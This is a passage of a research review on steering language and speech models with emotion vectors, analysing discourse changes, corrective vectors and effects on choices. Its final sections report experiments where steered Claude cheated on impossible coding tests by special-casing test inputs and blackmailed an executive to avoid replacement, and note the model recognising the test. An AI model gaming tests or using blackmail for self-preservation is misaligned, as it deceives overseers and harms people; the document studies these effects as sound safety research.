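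The term *p*α reverses when α changes sign. It describes the effect of a feature that the vector contains. If that feature is formality, for example, steering one way makes the text more formal and steering the other way makes it less formal. The term *q*α² describes an effect of steering that is the same in both directions. The tests pool four positive strengths with four negative ones of equal size, so *p*α averages to zero and only *q*α² is left. The rise in ambiguity and contradiction therefore looks like a general effect of steering rather than the effect of a feature the vectors contain.

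This argument is weaker for ambiguity because the score can't go below 0 and unsteered answers rarely contain any ambiguity. A vector that did contain ambiguity would raise the score in one direction but could hardly lower it in the other, so the average would still go up. The argument works better for features that can move both ways, such as formality, though it would help to see the results for each direction separately.

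Some of the contradictions seem to come from a conflict between the steering and the model's training. In one example, a user offers Qwen money for ideas on how to kick a friend's ex-boyfriend. Qwen refuses without steering, but when steered it picks the option of helping for money and then adds, "This response is not appropriate or ethical." A vector that makes a hotel complaint angrier doesn't have to overcome a refusal, so the contradiction figures may not apply to emotion vectors.

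In other examples the argument changes because the opinion does. Unsteered Qwen rejects the claim that advanced AI will bring society only benefits and lists job losses, bias and privacy among its reasons. Steered Qwen endorses the claim in two sentences. The judge recorded this as a loss of reasoning depth, but a model that agrees with an optimistic claim has less reason to list risks.

Adarsh and colleagues did not include a random-direction control. Without one, we can't tell whether the discourse changed because the vectors contain features of discourse, because a new opinion calls for different arguments, or because steering disturbs the model. The same three explanations could also apply if an emotion vector made replies less formal.

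*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a better controlled test, of a vector for explaining things by analogy in Gemma 2 9B. Random vectors of the same length left the study's overall score at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. Adding the analogy vector raised the score for analogies from 2.74 to 3.53, and subtracting it on prompts that naturally lead to analogies lowered that score from 3.22 to 2.41. This is the *p*α pattern, and it shows that a single vector can contain a way of explaining something. It doesn't show that random vectors don't affect ambiguity or contradiction, since a random vector is far more likely to muddle an answer than to fill it with analogies.

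### Restoring one feature at a time

Adarsh and colleagues also tried to undo the shifts by adding a second vector. For a feature such as formality, they took unsteered answers that the judge had scored 2, averaged the model's activations at the last token, and subtracted the average for unsteered answers scored 0. They then steered with both vectors at once:

*h* ← *h* + α*v*_b + *s*β*v*_d

Here *v*_b is the behaviour vector, which represents the opinion or disposition, and *v*_d is the discourse vector. The sign *s* is +1 if steering removed the feature and −1 if steering introduced it. The strength of the correction is β = *k*|α|, so it is proportional to the strength of the original steering.

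The correction could disturb the behaviour if the two vectors partly overlap. One variant therefore removes the overlap first:

*v*_d⊥ = *v*_d − [(*v*_d·*v*_b) / (*v*_b·*v*_b)] *v*_b

The remaining correction is orthogonal to the behaviour vector, so adding it doesn't move the activation along *v*_b at that layer. Another variant adds the correction at a different layer. All three versions performed about equally well. This makes sense for the orthogonal variant, which had little to remove because the average cosine similarity between behaviour and discourse vectors was close to zero at the middle layers, where the team intervened. The average covers several discourse features, so positive and negative overlaps could have cancelled. The behaviour vectors still changed the discourse despite the near-zero similarity.

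The team tried this on six features, using only answers whose score had gone from 0 to 2 or from 2 to 0. The correction restored the original score in 78 percent of cases:

| Feature | Restored |
|---|---|
| Evaluative language | 93% |
| Terminology | 86% |
| Formality | 83% |
| Reasoning depth | 80% |
| Contextualisation | 79% |
| Repetition | 48% |

Removing reasoning is easier than restoring it. The correction succeeded in 96 percent of cases where steering had added reasoning, but in only 63 percent of cases where steering had removed it.

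These rates are hard to interpret without a control. The team tried seven to nine values of *k* for each answer and counted a success if any of them restored the score. If an irrelevant vector restored the score 15 percent of the time, at least one of eight independent attempts would succeed in 1 − 0.85⁸, or 73 percent, of cases. Attempts on the same answer aren't independent, so the actual chance rate would be lower, but the team could have measured it with random correction vectors. The 78 percent figure also uses the best of the three versions for each model, feature and direction.

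The intended behaviour survived in 93 percent of the successful corrections, meaning that the model still preferred the same one of the two answers. The main exception was adding formality in Qwen, at 61 percent. This measure compares the model's scores for the two answers and ignores the text it writes. A preferred answer is not always a reliable sign of a changed disposition. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports a standardised steering effect, relative to random vectors, of 4.94 with the original answer encoding and about zero with a reversed one.

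An example from the repair experiment shows that option scores can miss changes in the text. The model is asked whether it would accept a ten-dollar bill that two people are arguing over, to end the argument. Unsteered Qwen declines and gives reasons. Steered Qwen accepts in a single sentence without reasons. After the correction, Qwen still accepts and explains that this could end the dispute, but adds that involving the authorities or a neutral mediator would be more appropriate. The correction restores the reasoning, but the reply no longer fully supports the steered opinion. If an emotion vector were corrected in the same way, a reply could likewise still count as angry after losing most of its anger.

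### The painter who predicts the future

The best published illustration of a change in discourse under an emotion vector comes from Sofroniew and colleagues. A user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they painted a flood six months before it happened, that their paintings predict the future, and that they are now scared to paint disasters. These are the main differences among four replies:

| | No steering | "Loving" +0.1 | "Loving" −0.1 | "Calm" −0.1 |
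|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Four points with bold labels | Short paragraphs, no headings or lists | Three bold headings with six bullet points | Bold heading, bullet points and a numbered list |
| Tests of the claim | Paint something specific and dated, and seal it with a witness | None | Post a dated painting publicly, with a timestamp | Demands timestamped photographs and witnesses |
| Address | Takes the fear seriously and suggests talking to someone | Praises "your gift", uses "we" and ends with a heart | Asks for details and never mentions the fear | Swears at the user and puts some words in capitals |
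| Stance | Coincidence is the likeliest explanation | The paintings are a "profound gift" | Chance or distorted memories could explain the matches | The user is psychotic and needs a psychiatrist |

Steering towards "loving" made the wording warmer and also removed the argument against the belief that the paintings come true. The default reply includes a question about how many paintings did not come true and a warning about confirmation bias. The "loving" reply has neither, and includes a suggestion to paint "the sunrise after storms" instead.

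The loss of structure could be part of what the vector contains, if loving passages in the source stories are continuous prose. It could also follow from the changed stance, because a reply that accepts the claim has no objections to put under headings, and the three structured replies all dispute the claim. The reply steered away from "calm" makes it less likely that emotion alone removes structure, because it is the most agitated of the four and still has a heading, bullet points and a numbered list.

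A follow-up could separate the two explanations by holding the model's stance constant. If every reply had to begin with the same sentence rejecting the claim, the "loving" model would have objections to make, and researchers could check whether it still organised them under headings. Alternatively, they could ask a question that calls for a list whatever the model's attitude to the user, such as what to pack for a week in the mountains.

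One example chosen by the researchers can't show how often any of this happens. The evidence on stance is broader. Sofroniew and colleagues scored replies to a set of similar scenarios and found that steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic and harsher. We would expect this reversal if the effect came from what the vectors represent. The researchers did not score layout, formality or the use of evidence.

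Similar changes in layout occur with methods and directions unrelated to emotion. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, observe that steering changes the wording, tone, formatting and organisation of a reply, while the reply generally still serves the purpose of the request. When a request for weight-loss advice is steered towards software installation, the reply includes instructions to "Download the meal-plan module" and adjust the calorie settings. Most of their example directions concern format or structure, so changes in format are expected. Their method also differs from steering with a vector, since it trains small add-ons to the model's weights and describes the desired concept in the prompt.

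They also compared the shifts their method produces with ordinary difference-of-averages vectors for 150 concepts. The two agreed better for broad changes, such as the language or output format of a reply, than for how a discussion develops or an argument is framed. If that reflects a limit of single vectors, an emotion vector would be more likely to capture a general tone than a way of arguing, and changes in argument would more often come from changes in content. But the comparison shows only that these vectors disagree with one method, and a different single vector might capture argument better.

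### What studies of emotion vectors have scored

Ratings of emotion-steered text have mostly covered emotion and clarity. The readers in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* scored six emotions and comprehensibility, and the main test in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* used a single scale for emotion.

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, come a little closer to discourse, because they scored coherence separately from fluency. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B include a useful comparison between an ordinary instruction and a difference-of-averages vector. Both produced the intended emotion in 74.6 percent of open-ended answers:

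| | Emotion success | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | not given | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Instruction | 74.6% | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Vector | 74.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |

Text can therefore express an emotion at about this rate with almost no loss of coherence, so most of the loss under the vector must have another cause. The success rate measures only whether a judge assigned the right emotion label, not how intense the emotion was. The steered answers may have been more intense, which could explain part of the gap in coherence. A coherence score also can't show what changed, since an angry letter can drop its evidence and numbered demands and still be coherent.

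### An experiment for emotion vectors

The missing experiment would repeat the measurements of Adarsh and colleagues with vectors for several emotions, random vectors of the same length and a few of the original opinion vectors. The prompts should let the emotion vary while the task stays the same, as a request for a complaint to a hotel does. The researchers would also need to count headings and list items and record the order of the points. One group of people should rate the emotion and another the discourse, so that an impression of anger doesn't affect the scores for formality.

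If an anger vector encodes a style of writing, adding it should change discourse differently from adding random or opinion vectors, and subtracting it should reverse the change. If all the vectors make text more ambiguous and less formal to a similar degree, the shift is weak evidence of a style specific to anger.

The next step would be to restore the discourse and see whether the emotion survives. With *v*_e as the emotion vector, the rule becomes

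*h* ← *h* + α*v*_e + *s*β*v*_d⊥

where *v*_d⊥ is now at right angles to *v*_e. The discourse vector should come from emotionally neutral texts, such as formal and informal instructions for descaling a kettle, so that it doesn't bring an emotion of its own. The researchers should choose β on separate prompts and then keep it fixed, to avoid counting lucky attempts as successes. They should also measure emotion in the text. The orthogonal correction leaves the activation's position along *v*_e unchanged at the steered layer by construction, so a score taken there would suggest that the emotion had survived whatever happened to the writing.

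If *E*₀, *E*_s and *E*_r are readers' average anger ratings for unsteered, steered and restored replies, the share of the added anger that survives is

*R* = (*E*_r − *E*₀) / (*E*_s − *E*₀)

Suppose steering raises anger from 1 to 4. If anger is still 3.5 after a correction restores the reply's original formality and layout, *R* is 0.83, and most of the increase didn't depend on those features. If anger drops to 1.5, *R* is 0.17. Applying a random correction of the same length would show how much anger any second correction removes.

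A low *R* could arise because readers perceive anger through informality, or because the correction itself adds calmness. Adding the discourse vector to unsteered text would help explain the result. If making a neutral reply more informal raises its anger rating, readers are treating informality as a sign of anger. If making it more formal lowers ratings for every emotion, formality may simply make feelings harder to see.

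Formality, layout, evidence and the order of points suit this test better than evaluative language, since a furious letter can have numbered demands and a receipt attached. The repair method restores evaluative language most reliably, but calling the hotel's conduct disgraceful is part of being angry about it, and a correction that removed all such judgements would remove anger almost by definition. Restoring those four other features together would be harder than anything the method has yet done, because Adarsh and colleagues corrected only one feature at a time. Even then, 16 percent of the successful corrections that a person checked contained repetition, and each further vector would add to the disturbance.

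## Speech experiments that keep the words fixed

Researchers can vary the emotion in speech while keeping the words fixed, because a person can say the same sentence angrily and then sadly, whereas changing the tone of a letter requires different words, punctuation or layout. *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli* (Major and Chatterjee, 2026) measures 1,440 recordings of 24 actors saying "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door" in eight tones. Neither sentence expresses a feeling, so listeners have to judge the emotion from vocal features such as pitch, loudness and timing.

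If steering makes a speech model's delivery of a fixed sentence sound angry, the anger can't come from a new topic, vocabulary or argument. Delivery is the spoken counterpart of expressive style, so this design tests whether a steering vector can convey an emotion through style alone. It doesn't show what else the vector would do if the words could change too.

### Steering Moshi's voice

Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, applied this design to Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. Moshi generates audio codes at 12.5 frames per second, and a decoder turns them into sound. Moshi also produces the words it is saying as text, in a stream called its inner monologue.

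The vectors came from ESD, a collection in which speakers read the same sentences in several emotions. Kuli took 800 English clips each for anger, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral speech, from ten speakers. For each clip, Kuli replaced Moshi's output codes with those of the recording and forced the transcript into its inner monologue, so that Moshi processed the recording as its own speech. Each vector is the usual difference in averages between emotional and neutral clips, taken over their last few frames. Because the sentences are the same across emotions, most of the effect of wording should cancel out.

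Kuli added the vectors at layers 0, 8 and 24, in every frame:

*h*ₗ ← *h*ₗ + α*w*ₗ*r*ₗ*v*ₗ

Here *v*ₗ has length 1, *r*ₗ is the typical length of the residual stream at layer *l*, *w*ₗ is 1 − *l*/31 and α is 0.30. The push is therefore 30 percent of the typical length at layer 0, 22 percent at layer 8 and 7 percent at layer 24.

In the main test, Kuli forced Moshi to say 720 emotionally neutral sentences. A classifier called emotion2vec scored the audio for each emotion from 0 to 1, and Kuli compared the results with its scores for real emotional speech. The word error rate is how often a speech recogniser's transcript differs from the forced sentence:

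| Steered towards | Score for that emotion | Real speech | Share of real score | Highest other emotion | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | – | 24.3% |
| Anger | 0.177 | 0.717 | 25% | Happiness, 0.328 | 32.2% |
| Happiness | 0.481 | 0.633 | 76% | Surprise, 0.276 | 61.8% |
| Sadness | 0.650 | 0.448 | 145% | Happiness, 0.037 | 51.4% |
| Surprise | 0.136 | 0.458 | 30% | Happiness, 0.463 | 71.5% |

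Speech steered towards anger or surprise scored highest for happiness. The steering vectors still added some of the requested emotion, since unsteered speech scored only 0.001 for anger and 0.004 for surprise. Four random vectors of the same length barely changed the scores.

Steered clips scored higher for sadness than real recordings, but the two scores aren't quite comparable. Kuli excluded steered clips with less than 1.5 seconds of voiced sound, because emotion2vec labels silence as sad, but did not apply this filter to the real recordings. A different set of real sad recordings that passed the filter averaged 0.720, which is higher than the steered score.

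In a second test, Moshi received an emotional recording and generated its own reply. Anger and surprise reached 26 and 31 percent of the real scores, almost the same as before, while sadness fell to 70 percent. Letting the model choose the words therefore seems to have added little emotion. However, only 29 to 42 percent of the steered replies had enough voiced sound to score, and Kuli did not score the transcripts separately, so we can't tell whether the wording became more emotional.

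### One direction for three emotions

The vectors for anger, happiness and surprise point in similar directions. Kuli split the ten speakers into two groups of five and built a set of vectors from each group. The anger vector from one group had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the other group's anger vector and 0.60 with its surprise vector. For happiness, the corresponding figures were 0.60 and 0.59. Changing the emotion as well as the speakers therefore lowered the similarity only slightly more than changing the speakers alone. Sadness was much more distinct. The similarity between the two groups' sadness vectors was 0.58 higher than the similarity between sadness and the nearest other emotion.

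Vectors built from the same voices also share features of those voices, so without splitting the speakers, different emotions looked considerably more alike. Wang, Bailey and Dang (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models*, found a similar mixing of speaker and emotion in the speech synthesiser CosyVoice2. The mixing was much stronger in the module that renders the sound than in the language model that plans the speech.

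Kuli argues that these gaps explain which emotions can be steered. This explanation fits sadness, but happiness has a gap of only 0.01 and still reached 76 percent of the real score. Perhaps all three vectors make Moshi's voice more energetic, and an energetic version of this voice sounds happy. Even without steering, the voice scored 0.163 for happiness and almost nothing for anger.

The activations contain information that separates the three emotions. A simple classifier (a probe) trained on layer 24 activations distinguished anger, happiness and surprise in new speakers with an accuracy of 0.678, compared with 0.333 by chance. Subtracting the activations for neutral speech leaves in whatever the emotions share, whereas a probe has to use the differences between anger and happiness to tell them apart. But a probe can also use information that has no effect on the speech the model generates,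 so its accuracy doesn't guarantee that a better steering vector exists.

The shared component is plausibly activation, the energy of the delivery. Anger and happiness both tend to raise pitch, loudness and speaking rate, while sadness lowers them. Major and Chatterjee found no significant difference in average pitch between happy and angry sentences for male or female actors. *Why 'piss' is ruder than 'pee'?*, a study of sound and emotional meaning, notes that earlier reviews commonly found no vocal features that reliably separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions. Energetic delivery is also more expressive, so the shared component could equally be expressiveness. The same ambiguity applies to arousal directions in text.

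### Removing part of the shared direction

Kuli next tried to remove what the vectors share. With *s* as the main direction common to all four emotion vectors, the adjusted vector is

*v*(β) = *v* − (1 − β)(*v*·*s*)*s*

At β = 1 the vector is unchanged, and at β = 0 it has no component along *s*. Kuli then rescaled every adjusted vector to the same length, which strengthens whatever remains. Suppose the anger vector has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with *s*, in line with the reported range of 0.89 to 0.94 for the three similar emotions. It consists of 0.90 units of the shared direction and 0.44 units of a part more specific to anger. Halving the shared part and rescaling changes these to 0.72 and 0.70, so the specific part becomes 60 percent stronger. Removing the shared part and rescaling more than doubles the specific part.

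These are the results for 240 sentences at each setting:

| β | Anger vector: anger score | Highest other emotion | Surprise vector: surprise score | Highest other emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 | Happiness, 0.334 | 0.139 | Happiness, 0.414 |
| 0.5 | 0.288 | Happiness, 0.162 | 0.044 | Happiness, 0.427 |
| 0.25 | 0.119 | Happiness, 0.081 | 0.043 | Sadness, 0.385 |
| 0 | 0.016 | Happiness, 0.040 | 0.031 | Sadness, 0.389 |

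With half the shared component, the anger vector now produced more anger than happiness, reaching 40 percent of the real score. Its word error rate also fell, from 32.2 to 22.6 percent. With none of the shared component, it produced almost no anger, even though the specific part was at its strongest. An angry delivery in this model therefore seems to need both parts. The sadness vector has little of the shared component, and its scores stayed between 0.644 and 0.701 throughout, so altering a vector does not by itself cause the changes seen for anger. Kuli chose β = 0.5 after seeing the results for these sentences, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

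After complete removal, the anger and happiness vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.56. The subtraction itself could produce a similar value, so this doesn't show that Moshi represents the two emotions as opposites. Subtracting the average of three vectors from each of them leaves remainders that sum to zero, and if the remainders are equally long, each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. Kuli's procedure is close to this, because three of the four vectors dominate *s*.

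Surprise got worse at every setting. At normal intensity, Major and Chatterjee's actors varied their pitch more in surprised sentences than in any other tone. Adding the same vector in every frame may be a poor way to make pitch rise and fall over a sentence, but Kuli did not test this.

### How reliable the scores are

One researcher ran this study on one model, compressed to 8-bit numbers, using one classifier and no human listeners. The classifier may be the biggest problem. In *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested emotion2vec on synthetic speech after annotators removed clips that didn't clearly convey the intended emotion. A version trained on human speech correctly labelled 99.6 percent of human clips from one collection, but only 15.3 percent of synthetic clips made from the same collection's transcripts.

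As a check, Kuli ran real recordings through Moshi and scored the re-rendered audio with emotion2vec. Surprise kept 77 percent of its score, so emotion2vec can detect surprise in Moshi's audio, and the surprise vector's failure is probably real. Anger kept only 40 percent. Kuli suggests that the codec, which converts between sound and codes, loses much of the anger and accounts for about half of the anger vector's shortfall. But emotion2vec may also be worse at recognising anger in synthetic speech.

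Human listeners, like the classifier, might mistake Moshi's surprised speech for happy speech, but they are less likely to misidentify its angry speech. In *The effects of vocal emotions and emotional context on the neural tracking*, people recognised about 55 percent of happy speech and 75 percent of angry speech, and the researchers attribute the lower figure to the overlap between happiness and surprise.

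The high word error rates also weaken the claim that the words stayed the same. The forced text was identical, but under surprise steering the recogniser's error rate was 71.5 percent, so listeners could have heard something very different from the script. Garbled words are unlikely to name an emotion, but slurring or strain could affect the score.

### Mixed emotions and contradictory words

Steering has worked better in systems designed to read text aloud. In *CoCoEmo*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) steered the synthesisers CosyVoice2 and IndexTTS2 using emotional and neutral recordings matched by speaker and, where possible, transcript. One test used sentences whose wording suggested a very different emotion from the target, such as "I'm fine" spoken in a frustrated voice. In CosyVoice2, steering raised the average probability of the target emotion from 0.197 to 0.504, compared with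 0.436 for a written instruction, while the word error rate fell from 9.2 to 8.7 percent. In IndexTTS2, steering raised the probability from 0.318 to 0.681, about the same as with the model's built-in emotion control.

A vector can therefore change delivery even when the words suggest a conflicting emotion. But these probabilities also come from emotion2vec, and the study's 10 to 13 listeners rated only how natural the speech sounded.

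The team also mixed emotions by adding their vectors in proportion:

*v*_mix = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + …

The weights add up to 1 and come from human ratings of an original recording. If two of three people labelled it happy and one sad, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. On one collection, the correlation between the intended ranking of emotions and the ranking of their increases was low in CosyVoice2, at 0.209, though higher than the 0.111 for a descriptive instruction. The strongest intended emotion also had the largest increase in 72 percent of clips, but a weak setting of the method from *EmoSteer-TTS* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reached 66 percent with a ranking correlation of about zero.

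A shared component would make mixing harder. If each vector is a common part *a* plus a specific part *e*ᵢ, and the weights *p*ᵢ add to 1, the mixture is *a* + *p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + …. The common part keeps its full strength while each specific part shrinks. This could help explain the weak control over proportions, if the vectors in CosyVoice2 overlap as Moshi's do.

Emotions can look more separate with other methods. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, kept text and speaker fixed in IndexTTS2 and selected the six features most specific to each of anger, happiness and sadness, with no overlap between the three sets. In a blind test, 20 listeners rated the emotional accuracy of speech steered with these features at an average of 3.22 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for ordinary difference-of-averages vectors and 1.82 for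 random features. Because the ordinary vectors did nearly as well, Kuli's poor results for anger may be due more to Moshi or the classifier than to averaging itself.

*Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026), by the same team, found more overlap among the parts of IndexTTS2 that carry emotion. It identified 23 to 27 components for each of three emotions, and 13 were common to all three. Replacing these components' activations with those from another emotion weakened the target emotion's internal score in 47 of 48 cases, so the same components can carry different emotions. Steering along a single direction changed pitch only 17 to 27 percent as much as intervening on the selected components, when both changed the internal score by the same amount.

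### What carries over to written text

Kuli's main lesson also applies to text. A vector labelled with one emotion may consist mostly of something that several emotions share. Researchers could build text vectors from two separate groups of authors and check whether one group's anger vector matches the other's anger vector better than it matches the other's disgust or fear vectors. They could also remove part of the shared direction and have readers rate the steered text for every emotion. A probe that distinguishes the emotions can't replace these checks, because it may use differences that the vectors barely contain.

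The confusion between anger and happiness in speech probably doesn't carry over to text, because words can easily convey whether something is pleasant or unpleasant, while pitch and loudness mainly convey how excited the speaker is. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, the anger vector made text seem more disgusted and much less joyful.

Writing has no close equivalent to the fixed-words design, because fixing the words leaves only punctuation, capitals and layout to vary. Kuli's vectors also come from recordings with largely matched sentences, so they should reflect little emotional vocabulary and few emotional events, whereas vectors from written stories can reflect plenty of both. A model that handles both text and speech would allow a more direct test. Researchers could build an anger vector from written stories and add it while the model reads neutral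 sentences aloud. If listeners heard anger, the vector would have to contain more than a preference for angry words. If they didn't, the result would be inconclusive, because the model might represent written and spoken anger in different directions.

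## Effects on choices and behaviour when the text shows no emotion

Emotion vectors also affect outcomes that leave little room for style, such as a choice between two letters or a decision to cheat on a coding task. These results are good evidence that the vectors do more than change style. They are weaker evidence that emotion changes the outcome, because a vector labelled "desperate" can also represent urgency, persistence or a willingness to bend rules.

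### Choosing between two activities

Sofroniew and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences among 64 activities, ranging from proofreading to planning a terrorist attack. They asked the model which of two activities, A or B, it would prefer, and began its answer with an opening bracket so that the next token would be a letter. They compared the model's scores for "A" and "B" on all 4,032 ordered pairs, without having it write a reply, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Admitting uncertainty ranked highest at 2,885, formatting data into tables got 1,374, and giving instructions for a mass-casualty attack ranked lowest at 521.

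They also asked the model how it would feel about each activity, and measured how strongly the activity's description activated each emotion vector. The Elo ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with activation of the "blissful" vector and −0.74 with activation of the "hostile" vector.

To find out whether the vectors influence the choice, they split the activities into two groups of 32 and added a vector only at the tokens that described activities in one group. The strength was 0.5, or half the typical length of the residual stream, at the middle layers. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. In chess, a player with a lead of *d* points should win a share of games equal to

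1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

By this formula, an activity with a 212-point lead wins 77 percent of comparisons, and one 303 points behind wins 15 percent. Across 35 vectors, the shift in ratings correlated at 0.85 with how closely the vector's activation tracked preference before steering.

The model answered with a single letter, which has no register, sentence length or punctuation, so written style can't explain these shifts. The researchers added the vector where the model read the options, not at the position where it chose the letter. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a vector that only favoured "A" would have no net effect. General disruption of the model is also an unlikely cause, because two interventions of equal strength had opposite effects, but the researchers describe no control that used a random vector.

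However, steering may have changed what the options seemed to be. In a separate check, the researchers asked the model to describe the steered activities. With the "blissful" vector at 0.3, it described defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference test, the description no longer mentioned fraud and was about brightening someone's day. With the "hostile" vector at 0.5, a description of explaining science became a string of insults. Part of the 212-point gain may therefore come from the model comparing an ordinary task with something vaguely wonderful. That would be a change in the activity's meaning, rather than in style or in the model's preference for the same activity.

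The 35 vectors are also not 35 independent confirmations, because a single pleasant-to-unpleasant scale could produce much of the 0.85 correlation. How closely a vector tracked preference correlated at 0.76 with how pleasant a language model rated the emotion. The researchers also chose vectors with both positive and negative links to preference, which tends to raise a correlation. The test shows that the vectors can influence choices through valence, but it provides little evidence on whether bliss and pride, for example, affect choices differently.

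Steering strongly affected preference only in the middle layers, although "blissful" and "hostile" activation correlated with preference about equally well across layers. In the base model, before any training as an assistant, an emotion's correlation with preference also predicted its steering effect (r = 0.87), so the pattern doesn't depend on the assistant's trained manner of speaking.

### Recognising danger and naming someone else's emotion

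Sofroniew and colleagues' Tylenol test shows what the vectors respond to, but doesn't test what they cause. In one version, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for help getting more. The early layers show no systematic difference at the digit that differs, but in the late layers the "terrified" vector is more active for the dangerous dose, especially just before the reply. The user sounds equally cheerful at both doses, so the vector can't be responding to an agitated style.

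Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, intervened on how models judge a writer's emotion. They used seven Gemma and Llama models and 9,870 texts labelled with the emotions their writers had reported. Each prompt ended with "the emotion implied is:", and the researchers compared the model's scores for six emotion words. They then looked for sparse-autoencoder features that affected the score of one emotion more than the others.

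Switching off these features changed many correct answers. In Gemma 2 9B, switching off the earliest emotion features changed fewer than 20 percent of them, while switching off those in the final layers changed up to about 80 percent. Copying feature activations from a text about one emotion into the model's processing of a text about another could also change the answer to the first emotion. Shu and colleagues report that steering the weaker features helped the models recognize emotions they had often missed.

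The answer is one word, so sentence style doesn't affect it. But the word names an emotion, so some of the features may simply make that word more likely. The larger effects near the end of the network fit that explanation. The preference test is stronger in this respect because its answers, "A" and "B", don't name emotions.

The study helps explain the earlier finding that readers found text steered towards disgust as angry as text steered towards anger. Features for disgust and anger tended to be active on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.48 across models, and some features affected answers about both emotions. The overlap between the two emotions therefore may not come only from the insults and swearing in steered text.

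### Cheating without emotional wording

Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model seven coding tasks with tests that no legitimate solution can pass. In one, a function has to sum 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than Python's built-in function. The test lists contain evenly spaced numbers, so a program can pass by checking a few entries and applying a formula, but it will give wrong answers for many other lists. An honest model would report that the time limit is too strict.

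The researchers steered at strengths from −0.1 to +0.1 and measured how often the model cheated across the seven tasks:

| Vector | Strength −0.1 | Strength +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | about 5% | about 70% |
| Calm | about 65% | about 10% |

These figures compare steering in opposite directions, so the rise from 5 to 70 percent isn't measured from the unsteered rate. For the list-summing task, the researchers also report the unsteered rate, 30 percent. Steering towards "desperate" or away from "calm" at a strength of 0.05 raised it to 100 percent, and reversing the direction of either vector lowered it to zero.

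In the published examples, the two ways of raising the rate produced very different text. With the "desperate" vector, the model's reasoning is in plain sentences. It identifies a pattern in the lists and writes a function that checks only ten entries. Sofroniew and colleagues found no clear sign of emotion in this transcript. With steering against "calm", the text includes "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT.", a question about whether the model is "supposed to CHEAT", and a celebration when the tests pass.

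Steering against "calm" could raise cheating by first changing the style, because a frantic line in capitals may make a reckless solution a more natural continuation. The model also cheats in the "desperate" transcript, which contains no frantic writing that could have had this effect.

But the researchers chose that transcript, so it doesn't show that the "desperate" vector generally leaves style unchanged. In another test, steering with the vector at the same strength produced a threatening email with capitals and a four-minute deadline. Coding may offer fewer occasions to express a feeling. A stronger test would have readers rate the emotion in every coding transcript without knowing which were steered. If cheating rose just as much among the transcripts with no visible emotion, expressive style could not explain the increase.

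Even when the text shows no emotion, steering might change behaviour by slightly changing word probabilities. After the failed test, the unsteered model writes that the expectations "might be too strict", while the steered one proposes to "look at the test more carefully". Neither phrase is emotional, but the second leads towards the trick. Researchers could rule out this effect by adding the vector only while the model reads the task and the failed result, and removing it before the model writes.

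The coding results also cover only seven tasks and two vectors, and the researchers describe no random-direction control. Reversing either vector reversed its effect, which makes general damage to the model an unlikely explanation. But without results for other vectors, such as anger or excitement, we can't tell whether desperation has a special role.

### What else the "desperate" vector may carry

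Something other than emotion in the source stories may explain the cheating. In the five published "desperate" stories, people keep trying after a refusal or a loss. One man goes to see a woman although he will be arrested if he contacts her again. A footballer left out of the national team sends the coach a 1,200-word email asking for another chance. A researcher who has lost his project sends copies of the work to his personal account. As Barenholtz notes, the first story is also full of words that tend to appear near "desperate".

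The characters in the "calm" stories mostly accept what has happened. A cook keeps chopping vegetables after the head chef leaves, a basketball player agrees to change position, and a man whose party has been cancelled decides this "works out fine".

The difference between the two vectors may therefore include how people respond to setbacks. On an impossible coding task, the honest response is to accept the setback. The "desperate" vector could increase cheating by making the model less likely to stop, and the "calm" vector could reduce it by making the model more likely to accept the setback. The "desperate" vector may also represent urgency. When the model replied to a user who was planning suicide, this vector was most active on direct appeals to call a crisis line, and Sofroniew and colleagues interpret that activity as tracking the urgency of the situation.

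Urgency and persistence are part of what people mean by desperation, so finding them in the "desperate" vector wouldn't make its label wrong. But it would change the explanation of the cheating. Researchers could test this by building a persistence vector from stories about people who keep trying without distress, such as an engineer patiently testing a twelfth design. If that vector raised cheating as much as the "desperate" one, the increase from the "desperate" vector would be poor evidence for a specifically emotional effect.

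### Blackmail and hidden emotions

In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. In one scenario, the unsteered model blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. Steering towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72 percent, and steering against "calm" raised it to 66 percent. Steering against "desperate" or towards "calm" lowered it to zero.

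Anger had a less regular effect. Blackmail was most common at a steering strength of about 0.025 and declined at higher strengths. At 0.1, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which left it with no secret to use as leverage. A lower blackmail rate therefore doesn't always mean better behaviour.

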